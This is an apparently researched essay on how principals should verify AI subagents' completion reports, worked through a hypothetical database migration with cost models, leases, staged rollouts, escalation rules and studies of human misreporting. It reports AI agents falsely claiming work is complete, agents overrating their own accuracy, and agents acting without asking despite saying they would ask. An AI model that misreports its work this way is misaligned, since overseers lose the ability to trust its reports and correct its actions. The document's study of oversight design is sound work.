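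A heartbeat shows that an agent is running, but not that its work is advancing. In o3-mini's worst Vending-Bench run, the model began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. For about 1,300 messages, it kept announcing that it was moving to the next day, and nothing happened. A heartbeat monitor would have missed the problem. Counting tool calls would have exposed o3-mini's failure, but not Haiku's, because Haiku was successfully sending emails about goods it already had.

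To detect progress, the principal needs to measure something that only the task would change, preferably by reading it from the environment. In the migration, this could be the number of tables on the new server. If the count stays at 140 for half an hour while the heartbeats continue, the subagent is still running but may be stuck. It could also be copying a very large table, so the time allowed should depend on the current step.

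### Leases

A lease gives its holder specified rights for a limited time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone change that file without the computer's approval.

In their example, a workstation opens a program and gets a ten-second lease on it. During those ten seconds, it can use its local copy without checking with the server, but after that it has to check again. Before a new version is installed, the server waits for every leaseholder to approve. If it can't reach one, it waits for that lease to expire.

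A status report's expiry time is an estimate of how long the reported state will last, whereas a lease prevents that state from changing. If the coordinating agent holds a lease on the old database until 2:30, and the database refuses all new orders until then, a correct 2:15 report that the tables match will stay correct until 2:30.

A lease also helps when a subagent goes silent. Suppose the subagent's permission to write to the new server expires after ten minutes unless the subagent renews it. The coordinating agent can wait for the permission to expire and then safely give the job to another subagent, without learning what happened to the first. The server has to enforce the time limit, because a subagent that freezes and later resumes may not notice that its permission has expired.

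The holder should treat the lease as slightly shorter than its stated term. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time the lease took to arrive and an allowance for differences between clocks. If delivery took five seconds and the clock allowance is ten seconds, a ten-minute lease is good for 9 minutes 45 seconds.

Short leases reduce the wait after a failure, but they need more renewals. Gray and Cheriton used measurements from a system with 0.864 file reads per second. With a ten-second lease, one request to the server covers about 1 + 0.864 × 10 = 9.6 reads. Keeping copies current then takes about 10% as many messages as it would without leases. By the same formula, a thirty-second lease would lower that to about 4%, but it would triple the longest wait for an unreachable holder.

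Leases protect only against changes that go through the system that enforces them. For example, a lease on store inventory lets a database refuse an order for those items, but it can't prevent a shoplifter from taking them.

### Reading the state again before committing

A principal can guard against old reports in three steps:

1. Timestamp the observation behind each claim, as in the report form described earlier.
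2. Set an expiry time at the earliest of the break-even age, the next scheduled change and the end of any lease the report depends on.
3. Read the state again immediately before committing, even if the report has not expired.

Suppose the coordinating agent in the migration finishes its checks at 2:27, with ordering paused until 2:30. The last full comparison was at 2:15, when the latest order on the old server was number 88,412. The coordinating agent can confirm that ordering is still paused and that the latest order is still 88,412, without repeating the whole comparison. If the number is now 88,415, three orders are missing from the new server, and the subagent has to copy them before the switch.

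Checking the order number is enough only if it reflects every change that matters. If staff can edit customers' addresses, the coordinating agent has to check the log of those edits too. It should read from the live database, because a dashboard or saved copy may be several minutes old.

Some time will pass between the last reading and the action. If a state lasts eight hours on average, the chance that it changes during a five-second gap is 0.017%, which is an expected loss of about $3.50 on the $20,000 switch. The coordinating agent can close this gap if the database can check the order number and block new orders in a single operation. The switch then goes ahead only if the latest order is still 88,412. If the coordinating agent can't make a final reading, it may have to wait or commit in stages.

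## Acting when a report cannot be verified in time

Suppose the subagent reports at 2:20 that the migration is complete, but the program that compares the two databases is down until 4:00. Ordering can stay paused only until 2:45, so the coordinating agent has to decide what to do with the customers before it can verify the report.

### Three reasons for a missing check

| Case | Example | What stays open |
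|---|---|---|
| The check comes later | The comparison program is back at 4:00 | What to do until then |
| The check costs too much | Phoning all 10,000 customers to confirm their details would cost $50,000 | How often such reports are false, and how much loss to accept |
| No check exists | The subagent says it made no other copy of the customer data | Whether the claim is true, perhaps for good |

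Until the report can be checked at four, the coordinating agent should take only actions that the company can undo or absorb if the comparison fails.

When a check costs too much, the value-of-checking rule may favour acting without it, even though the report remains unverified. But a principal that never checks never learns how often its delegate falsely reports work as complete. Phoning 100 randomly chosen customers for $500 would give it an estimate of that rate.

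Waiting doesn't help when no check exists. If a subagent claims it made no other copy of customer data, a leak could disprove the claim, but years without a leak would not prove it. The principal can only limit how much depends on the claim, for instance by replacing customers' names with codes before handing over the data.

### Moving 5% of customers first

The table compares four options for the coordinating agent at 2:20, assuming that 11% of such reports are false and a bad switch costs $20,000. Waiting costs $300 for a second pause in ordering and $100 for the comparison.

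| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Switch every customer now | $2,200 |
| Wake the engineer | $500 |
| Leave customers on the old server and compare at 4:00 | $400 |
| Move 5% of customers, then the rest if nothing goes wrong | $110 |

The last figure is 11% of $1,000, where $1,000 is 5% of the full loss. It is by far the lowest, but it depends on the assumptions that the first stage reveals any failure before the other customers move and that losses scale with the number of customers moved.

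The first assumption often fails. Let *d* be the share of failures that the first stage reveals and *s* the share of customers in it. A failure that comes to light costs *sL*, and one that doesn't costs the full *L*, so:

expected loss = *pL* × [*ds* + (1 − *d*)]

| Failures that the first stage reveals | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | $110 |
| 90% | $319 |
| 80% | $528 |
| 50% | $1,155 |

If the first stage reveals less than about 81% of failures, waking the engineer is cheaper, provided the engineer always makes the right decision.

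A stage is more likely to expose a fault when more customers use the new server during it. Suppose the missing tables affect one customer in a hundred. The 5% stage contains 500 customers, but if only ten of them log in during the night, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten is affected. The coordinating agent needs about 300 active customers for a 95% chance that at least one is affected. It should therefore keep the stage open into the morning and choose the 500 at random rather than taking the newest customers, who may have no data in the tables that failed to copy.

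The second assumption fails when part of the loss is fixed. If a single corrupted account means the company must spend $5,000 notifying a regulator, and only the other $15,000 scales with the number of customers, the expected loss of the 5% stage rises from $110 to about $630. Deleting the old database can't be staged this way, because customers on both servers may still need it.

### Waiting and keeping a way back

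Waiting makes sense when evidence is on its way and the delay does less harm than it prevents. The task must also be safe to pause. If a migration is half finished and ordering is paused, the coordinating agent should resume ordering on the old server before it waits.

Being able to reverse a decision lowers the loss if it turns out to be wrong. If the new server copies every order to the old one, the company can switch back with little loss. Suppose this cuts the loss from a bad switch to $3,000. The expected loss from switching everyone is then $330, which is less than the cost of waking the engineer.

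Tomašev and colleagues propose that a principal respond to a failure according to whether the failed subtask is reversible. If it is, the system can hand it to another delegate automatically. If it is critical and irreversible, the system should stop the work or call a person. Zhu and Cai similarly place "reversible action under approval" between recommending an action and changing the system directly.

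The principal has to test a rollback before relying on it. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the same applies to an untested rollback. The rollback must also remain available until the failure is likely to show. If the damage appears only in the month-end invoices, a fallback that the company deletes after a week offers no protection. Some effects cannot be undone, such as an email sent to every customer or data that an outsider has already read.

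### Holding back payment or access

If an outside contractor runs the subagent, the company can pay part of the fee now and the rest after the first invoice run. The company can then withhold the rest if the report proves false, which gives the contractor a reason to fix the fault.

A holdback needs a release condition that the principal can observe. "Thirty days without complaints" is a weak condition if customers can't tell that records are missing. "Invoice totals within 0.1% of last month's method" is better because the contractor can fail it even if no one complains.

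Limiting access can serve the same purpose. The company could let the subagent write to the new server but allow only someone else to delete the old one. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest granting access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts. Zhu and Cai's general rule is to expand an agent's permissions only where there is evidence that its operators can detect failures, recover safely and keep its authority within bounds, and an unverified report of "complete" doesn't provide that evidence.

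### Challenge periods and bonds

The bond that Tomašev and colleagues propose works with a challenge period. Applied to the contractor, it would run as follows:

1. Before the work starts, the contractor places a bond with a program that also holds the company's payment.
2. The contractor reports completion, and the challenge period begins.
3. If the company does nothing, the program treats the task as successful. It pays the contractor and returns the bond.
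4. If the company objects, it posts a bond of the same size.
5. The program tries to settle the dispute automatically. If it can't, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.
6. The program releases or confiscates the money according to the ruling.

This suits a check that comes later, since payment can wait for the evidence. The bond has to be large enough to matter. If *q* is the chance that the company discovers the failure and wins its challenge in time, the audit formula given earlier implies that a false claim to the $300 bonus doesn't pay if:

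bond ≥ $300 × (1 − *q*) / *q*

| Chance of a successful challenge | Smallest bond that removes the incentive |
|---|---|
| 60% | $200 |
| 20% | $1,200 |
| 5% | $5,700 |

The matching bond discourages frivolous challenges, but it can also discourage valid ones. Suppose the company recovers its $300 if it wins a challenge and forfeits its $1,200 bond if it loses. It should challenge only if it is more than 80% sure of winning. If it would also receive the contractor's bond when it wins, that threshold falls to about 44%. Tomašev and colleagues don't specify where the confiscated money goes, although this affects how often a principal would challenge.

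The scheme doesn't work if a failure is discovered too late. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering the delegate's reputation score in that case, but the money would already be gone. The period should run past the first event that would expose a failure, so seven days is too short for a fault that appears in month-end invoices.

The procedure also fails when nobody reviews the report. Step 3 counts a lack of response as success, so the principal should leave the report's verification field at "unchecked" after the period ends. If no check exists, the panel has no more evidence than the principal had.

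A bond may deter a false report without covering the damage from one. A $1,200 bond leaves $18,800 of the $20,000 loss from a bad switch uncovered, and few small contractors could post the full amount. Tomašev and colleagues list attacks on the scheme itself, including collusion between agents and flaws in the program that holds the money. They also worry that people who can't afford thorough verification will rely on unverified reports, and they call for a minimum level of reliability for everyone. The design is a proposal and has not been tested.

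### Finding a second source

A second source is useful only if it could contradict the first. If the coordinating agent asks another agent to read the subagent's report and logs, both agents will miss whatever the logs omit. The shop's card payment processor is a better source, because its count of last week's orders doesn't come from either database.

Suppose an independent source would flag 80% of failed migrations and never flag a good one. If it flags nothing, the expected loss of a full switch falls to about $480, much as it did after the imperfect comparison described earlier. If half of the source's information comes from the subagent, so that it flags only 40% of failures, the expected loss when it flags nothing is still about $1,380.

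AI agents can make the same errors even when they share no data. Tomašev and colleagues warn that many agents could fail together if they depend on a few underlying models, and Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents. Two copies of one model may both misread "236 files checked" as "no errors found".

Rewarding agents for agreeing can make them more likely to accept a false report. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a verification method in which several agents judge an outcome and those that give the majority answer are rewarded. If each agent expects the others to accept a confident report, "complete" is the answer most likely to earn the reward. The method is safer when every agent has to read the environment state for itself.

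### A threshold for escalation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for an agent that can either act on its own judgement or hand the decision to a person. If a correct action costs nothing and the person always decides correctly, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below:

1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

For the full switch, the threshold is 1 − $500/$20,000 = 97.5%. The report has an 89% chance of being true, so the coordinating agent should wake the engineer rather than switch everyone.

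But a full switch is rarely the only alternative to escalating. If the coordinating agent can move 5% of customers first, and every failure would show up at that stage, an error costs $1,000 and the threshold drops to 50%. An agent that considers only acting fully or escalating will wake people for decisions it could have made safe by itself.

The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the chance of being right. An agent that overrates its chances by ten percentage points would put the migration at 99% and switch everyone. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) addresses the same problem for a weaker model that can pass its work to a stronger one. The weaker model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands the work over when doing so has the better expected result. In the paper's analysis, the method's success depends on how accurate those estimates are. The paper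 leaves open whether current models' signals are accurate enough.

For a status report, the principal has a better starting point than the delegate's confidence: the false-completion rate from its own past checks.

### One engineer, several agents

The $500 for waking the engineer can vary. If three other agents also need the engineer, their questions and the migration's will delay each other. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can search existing records for missing information, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

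Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let *p* now be the chance that the records contain the answer and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

*p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ]

Suppose the subagent needs to know whether to move closed accounts. There is a 60% chance that an old support ticket contains the answer, and if that ticket exists, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. If each search fails, the chance falls to 21% for the second, 14% for the third and 8% for the fourth. At some point, asking the engineer takes less effort than continuing to search.

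An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier. The subagent can copy the open accounts while it waits for the engineer's answer, so the wait delays its work less than if it asked after copying them. It can also keep looking for the ticket and withdraw the question if the ticket turns up.

Wang and colleagues prove that ranking each task separately cannot always give the best order for answering questions, because the best order depends on which other tasks are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that people's answers are always right and that the agents know the probabilities, so the savings in a real company could be smaller.

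A simpler measure is to change the threshold with the workload. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when it is short-staffed. For the migration, if waking the engineer tonight would cost $1,500 because of another emergency, the threshold for a full switch would fall from 97.5% to 92.5%. An 89% chance would still justify the call if the coordinating agent had no cheaper option.

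### What to put in the message

An engineer who wakes to "Migration status uncertain, please advise" has to do the investigation that the coordinating agent has already done. A useful message has six parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new server holds every row that the old one held at 2:15 |
| Evidence | The subagent's comparison log, run 4, which nobody has repeated |
| Age | 10 minutes at 2:25 |
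| Unverified | Invoice totals, and performance with many customers at once |
| Decision needed | May I move a random 5% of customers to the new server now? |
| Deadline | 2:45, when ordering must resume. Without an answer, I will resume it on the old server |

The deadline should come with a default action, which should be the easiest one to reverse. Otherwise, an engineer who misses the call makes a decision without knowing it.

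How an agent words its request for a decision also matters. In an experiment in *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), AI agents sometimes stopped to ask before acting, and the researchers always replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." Of the 120 questions that only asked for permission, 97.5% led to the action. The share was 75% when the agent also asked for information, 65% when it offered an alternative and 33% when it asked about timing. A tired engineer may reply "yes" to "Should I move 5% now, or wait for the comparison?", which doesn't tell the agent which option to take.

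A request for permission should also be separate from a request for a missing fact. The engineer may be the only person who can approve the switch, but anyone in accounts could tell the subagent how to treat closed accounts.

### Alarm fatigue

If the coordinating agent woke the engineer for every completion report, and 11% were false, the engineer would find nothing wrong 89% of the time. Intensive-care nurses face a similar proportion of alarms that need no response. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites estimates of about 820 alarms per patient per day, more than 80% of which require no action. In interviews for another study, *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described silencing an alarm that kept sounding for the same patient. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden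 drop in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than a million computer reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

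The researchers also followed six new reminders and found that acceptance did not steadily decline as the reminders aged. This suggests that the number of reminders and their repetition reduce acceptance more than familiarity does. The study compared clinicians' records and didn't change anyone's reminders, so it can't prove that cutting repeats would raise acceptance. Ignoring a reminder also isn't always a mistake, since many may have been irrelevant.

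People who supervise AI agents may behave similarly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic had a reason to stress the weakness of human review, because it was explaining a feature that replaces much of it.

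The software vendor Hyrax reports more detailed figures that it attributes to Anthropic. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. These figures are second-hand, and people may reject a plan only because they want a different one. If the figures are accurate, the engineer would review the switch more carefully if the principal asked for approval of the whole plan rather than each command.

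The coordinating agent should therefore combine related questions, update an open request when something changes instead of sending it again, and withdraw a question that no longer needs an answer. Tomašev and colleagues add that a system should let low-risk steps proceed without interruption and require a written justification from the overseer only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

### Tests of whether agents ask for help

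All this assumes that the agent recognises when it needs help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated person for this information. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

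| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is steep partly because the test required agents to resolve every gap to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore failed most database tasks even though it resolved 61% of the gaps in them. The two GPT models asked too few questions, resolving between 14% and 27% of the gaps. Gemini resolved 59% of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions there were irrelevant.

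Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database instructions without letting it explore the data, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A principal should invite questions before the work begins, but it will also need to leave a way to ask them later.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied timing by leaving a piece of information out of an agent's instructions and supplying it at a chosen point in the task. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

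| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal lost about three-quarters of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. Late answers about inputs were worse than no answer, but in programming tasks, an answer about missing rules still helped at 90%. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages matter less than the early drop for goals.

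The researchers then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, too late for an answer about the goal to help much.

Pochampally had ten models judge proposed actions in short scenarios, then carry out some of the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model chose to ask first less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of the tasks. The study doesn't identify the cause, because the two settings differed in several ways, including that nobody mentioned permission in the second. Even so, a principal can't rely on an agent's answer to "Would you check with me first?" to predict what it will do.

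When Pochampally varied whether an action could be undone, the models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often if it could not. Some of the paired scenarios also differed in another way, so part of the gap may have another cause.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ widely in when they escalate. They gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when the rule was about 53% accurate, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. Neither figure would be high enough for the full switch. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation.

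Clear instructions help a good deal. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 75.8% of the time when told that an error was four times as bad as escalating, up from 64.7%. This rose to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B improved only with both changes, from 62.0% to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of the trade-off calculation, it was right almost every time, but its accuracy fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure.

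In Pochampally's tests, three models that had an explicit written rule about when to ask applied it correctly in at least 97% of cases. "Ask before you delete anything from the old server, or move more than 500 customers" is therefore a better instruction than "Use your judgement and ask if unsure". No written rule covers every gap an agent may meet, and the models in HiL-Bench did badly on gaps that no rule covered. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions, which improved both its questions and its completion rate. The gains carried over between programming and database work.

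### Escalation of commitment

The principal can also misjudge when to stop. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in which business students played executives dividing research money between a company's divisions. Some chose which division to fund first, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. When the chosen division then did badly, the students who had picked it themselves gave it more new money than those who had inherited the choice. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, where "escalation" means committing more resources, not passing a decision to someone else.

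Reports that nobody can verify make the pattern easier to fall into. Suppose the migration has failed twice, and the subagent now reports that it has found the problem and is nearly done. The manager who chose the subagent has a motive to believe it. Another attempt costs $1,000, has a 30% chance of working, and would be worth $2,500 if it worked. The attempt returns $750 on average, so the manager should stop, whether the first two attempts cost $500 or $50,000.

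Committing in stages carries the same danger, because each stage adds to what the company has already invested, so the coordinating agent should record the condition for the second stage before it begins the first. "Move the rest if 300 active customers have produced no missing records by noon" is harder to reinterpret than "Move the rest if things look good".

A stopping rule does this for the whole task. For the migration, it might end the work after two failed comparisons or $2,000 of spending, whichever comes first. The principal should be able to observe the trigger without the delegate's report, or an optimistic report could postpone it indefinitely. Staw's result also suggests giving the decision to continue to someone who didn't choose the original course.

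The principal can also prepare the alternative in advance. Tomašev and colleagues describe a contract clause that names a backup agent and transfers the task and its payment to that agent if the first one misses a deadline for proving its progress. The backup can then start without anyone having to admit a mistake first.

Strict rules will end some tasks that one more attempt would have finished. They can also cause a job to move back and forth between delegates that are barely able to do it. Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting this with waiting periods and rising fees for repeated transfers. A principal can allow exceptions for new evidence, such as a successful comparison on a spare copy of the database, but should not count another report that the work is nearly done.

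## Reports from people and reports passed through several levels

People have reasons to misreport that AI agents may lack, and some checks affect the two differently. A manager who admits that a project is failing may lose a bonus, a promotion or a job, and remembers what happened to the last person who admitted it. A subagent usually has no career to protect and no memory of what happened to others who reported failure.

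### How project managers shade their reports

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied 56 experienced software project managers in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. The managers biased their reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. At those rates, more than 40 of every 100 reports would make the project look better than it was, and fewer than 20 would make it look worse. The figures come from *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, a 2014 MIT Sloan Management Review article in which Mark Keil and co-authors review their own research.

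The 60% isn't comparable with the 37% of coding agents' reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, because they compared specific claims with a log. A manager who calls a project "on track" when two of its five parts are late has slanted a judgement, and there may be no log entry that disproves it.

Managers can also misjudge a project's status before they bias their report of it. Suppose a project is 60% complete and its manager believes it is 70% complete. An optimist might report 80% and a pessimist 62%. Keil and co-authors found that pessimists gave the most accurate reports because their caution offset their misjudgments.

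### Why bad news arrives late

Their article brings together several studies of what makes people withhold bad news.

| People studied | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| About 250 team members on state government projects | Ambitious people and risk-takers were more likely to misreport |
| 162 professionals in the United States and 192 in Singapore | The Americans responded more strongly to their work climate and to rewards for accuracy |
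| Members of the Project Management Institute, given an imaginary failing project | Trust in the supervisor had the strongest effect on willingness to speak up |
| Project managers describing their own reports | The more power an executive had over their careers, the more optimistic the reports |

Most of this evidence comes from surveys and imagined situations, so it is more useful for identifying likely reasons than for measuring their effect on real projects.

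Another of the studies found that employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought they were responsible for it, or if they thought there was still time to fix it. A simple calculation shows why. Let *b* be the cost to an employee of reporting a problem today, *B* the cost if the principal discovers it later, and *h* the chance of fixing it unnoticed. Keeping quiet is cheaper for the employee when:

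*b* > (1 − *h*)*B*

Suppose an engineer finds a fault in the migration plan. Reporting it would cost the engineer a $1,000 bonus, and getting caught hiding it would cost $2,000. If the engineer has a 60% chance of fixing it first, silence costs 0.4 × $2,000 = $800 on average, less than the bonus, so the engineer says nothing. The company then has a 40% chance of losing $20,000 on a bad switch, an expected loss of $8,000.

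If the company lets people who report early keep half the bonus, reporting costs the engineer $500, so the engineer speaks up. Raising the penalty for concealment to $3,000 would also work, because silence would then cost $1,200. But an engineer who has already kept quiet for a week would have more to lose by confessing.

This is the practical reason to protect people who report bad news. One person Keil and co-authors interviewed had written many reports about a project's problems and escalated them repeatedly. The managers took this person to lunch, expressed their thanks and then fired them. Anyone who saw that would have assigned *b* a high value. The protection should cover only the act of reporting. The principal should still be free to deal with careless work, because otherwise people could escape responsibility for any mistake by reporting it first.

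Protection is of little use if the principal ignores the news. In late March 2013, an outside consulting firm warned of many of the problems that later affected HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance site that opened that October. Some White House officials heard the firm's findings in April, but some lawmakers said that Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. In an experiment with 60 students, also described in MIT Sloan Management Review, the messenger's credibility affected whether they considered a negative report relevant. In a follow-up study, people more often ignored a messenger who had no official role in reporting problems. A principal can give someone that role before the work starts.

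### False compliance reports in the US Army

False reports can also become routine when the principal asks for the impossible. For *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) talked with scores of US Army officers about the training and other duties they had to certify. They cite a 2002 study that found company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. On those totals, a commander could complete at most 86% of the training, so a report of 100% had to be false.

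Few officers felt able to report the shortfall. One explained that a commander who truthfully reported 85% would look like a failure beside all the others who had reported 100%. Many began by denying that they had ever made a false report, and hints of one usually emerged only after about 20 minutes of discussion. A principal who simply asks people whether their reports are accurate will probably be told at first that they are.

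Some of the false reports had genuine documents behind them. One captain described nine-man squads in which the "smartest dude" took an online course nine times, once under each man's name. Every certificate recorded a completed course, so an inspector who counted certificates would not have noticed that one man had taken the course for the whole squad.

The officers took more care over reports when they understood the purpose. One said that calls for casualty evacuation were timely and accurate because everyone knew why they mattered. Every contact with the enemy required a "storyboard", a set of slides describing it, and a senior officer said that people left contacts unreported to avoid making one. A principal that demands a long form for "blocked" but a single word for "complete" gives an agent the same incentive to avoid reporting that it is blocked.

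Wong and Gerras's study suggests that false reports can persist even when the recipients know about them. A staff officer at the Pentagon said of the figures arriving there, "Nobody believes the data." Several of the people receiving the reports had once filed similar ones. The study does not show how often reports were false, because Wong and Gerras did not count false reports or select officers at random.

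### Audits, distrust and close monitoring

The evidence on whether more auditing improves reporting is mixed. Keil and co-authors studied state government managers who reported to an oversight board and found several cases in which audits made reporting worse. Managers tried to hide a project's true state from the auditors. The auditors concluded that the managers were dishonest or incompetent and increased their scrutiny, which led the managers to hide more.

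On the other hand, *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information-systems professionals on government projects, found more bias in projects that lacked controls, and in large or important ones. Both findings can be true, because a control might be a test that the manager accepted before the work began, whereas the auditors in the first study arrived when the two sides already distrusted each other. Neither study directly compares these two kinds of checking, but the safer choice is to agree on the checks early and apply them to everyone.

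Monitoring can also harm the people it covers. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing body of research linking the software that manages ride-hailing and logistics workers to worse jobs, stress and health risks. This software also assigns work and enforces rules, so monitoring may be only part of the cause. Still, a principal should hesitate to log an engineer's every keystroke just because it logs a subagent's every command. It can often get better evidence by recording changes to the database, whoever makes them, than by monitoring the engineer's screen.

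### Human and AI delegates compared

| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Pay, reputation, keeping the job, helping colleagues | Habits that training rewarded, often with no evident motive |
| Memory | Remembers how the principal treated earlier bad news | May know only what its instructions and files contain |
| Fear of blame | A common reason to delay a report | No career to protect, though training may have a similar effect |
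| Response to audits | May become more careful, or better at hiding things | Little change unless the audit affects training or appears in the instructions |
| Records | Phone calls and physical work may leave none | Software can log every tool call |

State checks work the same way for reports from people, because a database comparison gives the same result whoever copied the tables. Tests agreed in advance and expiry times also work, as does the break-even rule if the principal uses a false-completion rate for that person and that kind of work. Tracing a claim to a logged action works only if the person's work leaves a log, which the principal has to arrange beforehand because it can't recover an unrecorded phone call. Probes that read a model's internal numbers have no equivalent for people.

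Conversation is a better check on people than on agents. Wong and Gerras argue that lying gets easier with distance. They think most officers would be extremely uncomfortable telling a superior face to face that their unit had completed training it had skipped, but less uncomfortable ticking a box that says so. Keil and co-authors also recommend asking people at different levels who are close to the project. A second engineer may have watched a different part of a migration, but a second copy of an agent reading the same log has seen nothing new.

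### When an AI agent hands work to a person

Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can phone American businesses to book appointments or ask about stock. According to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, Meta enabled human callers for half its employees after problems such as businesses hanging up on the AI. A vice-president wrote that in some tests human callers raised the success rate to between 95% and 98%. Employees objected that contractors could see sensitive information. The vice-president admitted that Meta should have made proper disclosures first and said it had withdrawn the feature for now.

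Muse gives the user a transcript and a summary after each call, according to Gulf News' *Meta tests humans to handle some calls made through its Muse AI*. The transcript can include details that a summary might omit. One employee who had asked Muse to negotiate an internet bill learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist remark.

A transcript only records what people said. If a receptionist says "You're booked for Tuesday" but forgets to enter the appointment, the transcript will support a booking that doesn't exist. The same uncertainty applies to Meta's success rate, which would be higher if callers counted promises than if they counted only confirmed appointments.

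Users of such services often can't tell who did the work. Shivam writes in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that in 2019 about a quarter of calls by Google's Duplex began with a human caller, and people had to step in on 15% of the rest, so people took part in roughly 36% of calls. A report should state whether a person or an AI did each step, because the two leave different records and make different mistakes.

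On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can hire people for errands and inspections. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* describes how an agent could confirm the work from photos or video and then release payment. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises that the site holds payments in escrow until then. This protects the agent from paying for nothing, but the worker only has to pass whatever check releases the money, and could do that with a year-old photo of the right shopfront.

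| Person's report | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I booked the appointment" | The call transcript | A confirmation from the salon's booking system |
| "The shop is open" | A photo of the shopfront | A photo that includes a code the agent sent minutes earlier |
| "I disconnected drive 4" | A photo of a loose drive | The server's log, showing drive 4 going offline at that time |
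| "I delivered the parcel" | The courier's note | A message from the recipient |

The code makes it harder to reuse an old photo, although someone can add the code with image-editing software. For an expensive decision, the agent should check a system that the worker doesn't control or send a second person who hasn't heard the worker's answer.

The agent can also misjudge the worker. It may reject a good photo because of poor light, and the worker then loses the fee. Financial Express found no mention of insurance or worker protection on the site. Early figures showed more than 160,000 people signed up but only 81 agents posting jobs, so workers had little bargaining power. An AI principal that can withhold a person's pay should give that person a way to appeal to another person.

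### How a caveat gets lost

When a contractor makes a call for Muse, the user's summary has already passed through two levels. Longer chains are common in companies. Suppose the subagent in the migration writes, "I have not tested invoice totals." The coordinating agent, the engineer and the operations manager each rewrite the report before it reaches the chief executive. If each level drops the caveat with probability *d*, it survives *n* levels with probability:

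(1 − *d*)ⁿ

| Chance that each level drops the caveat | Survives one level | Survives three | Survives five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
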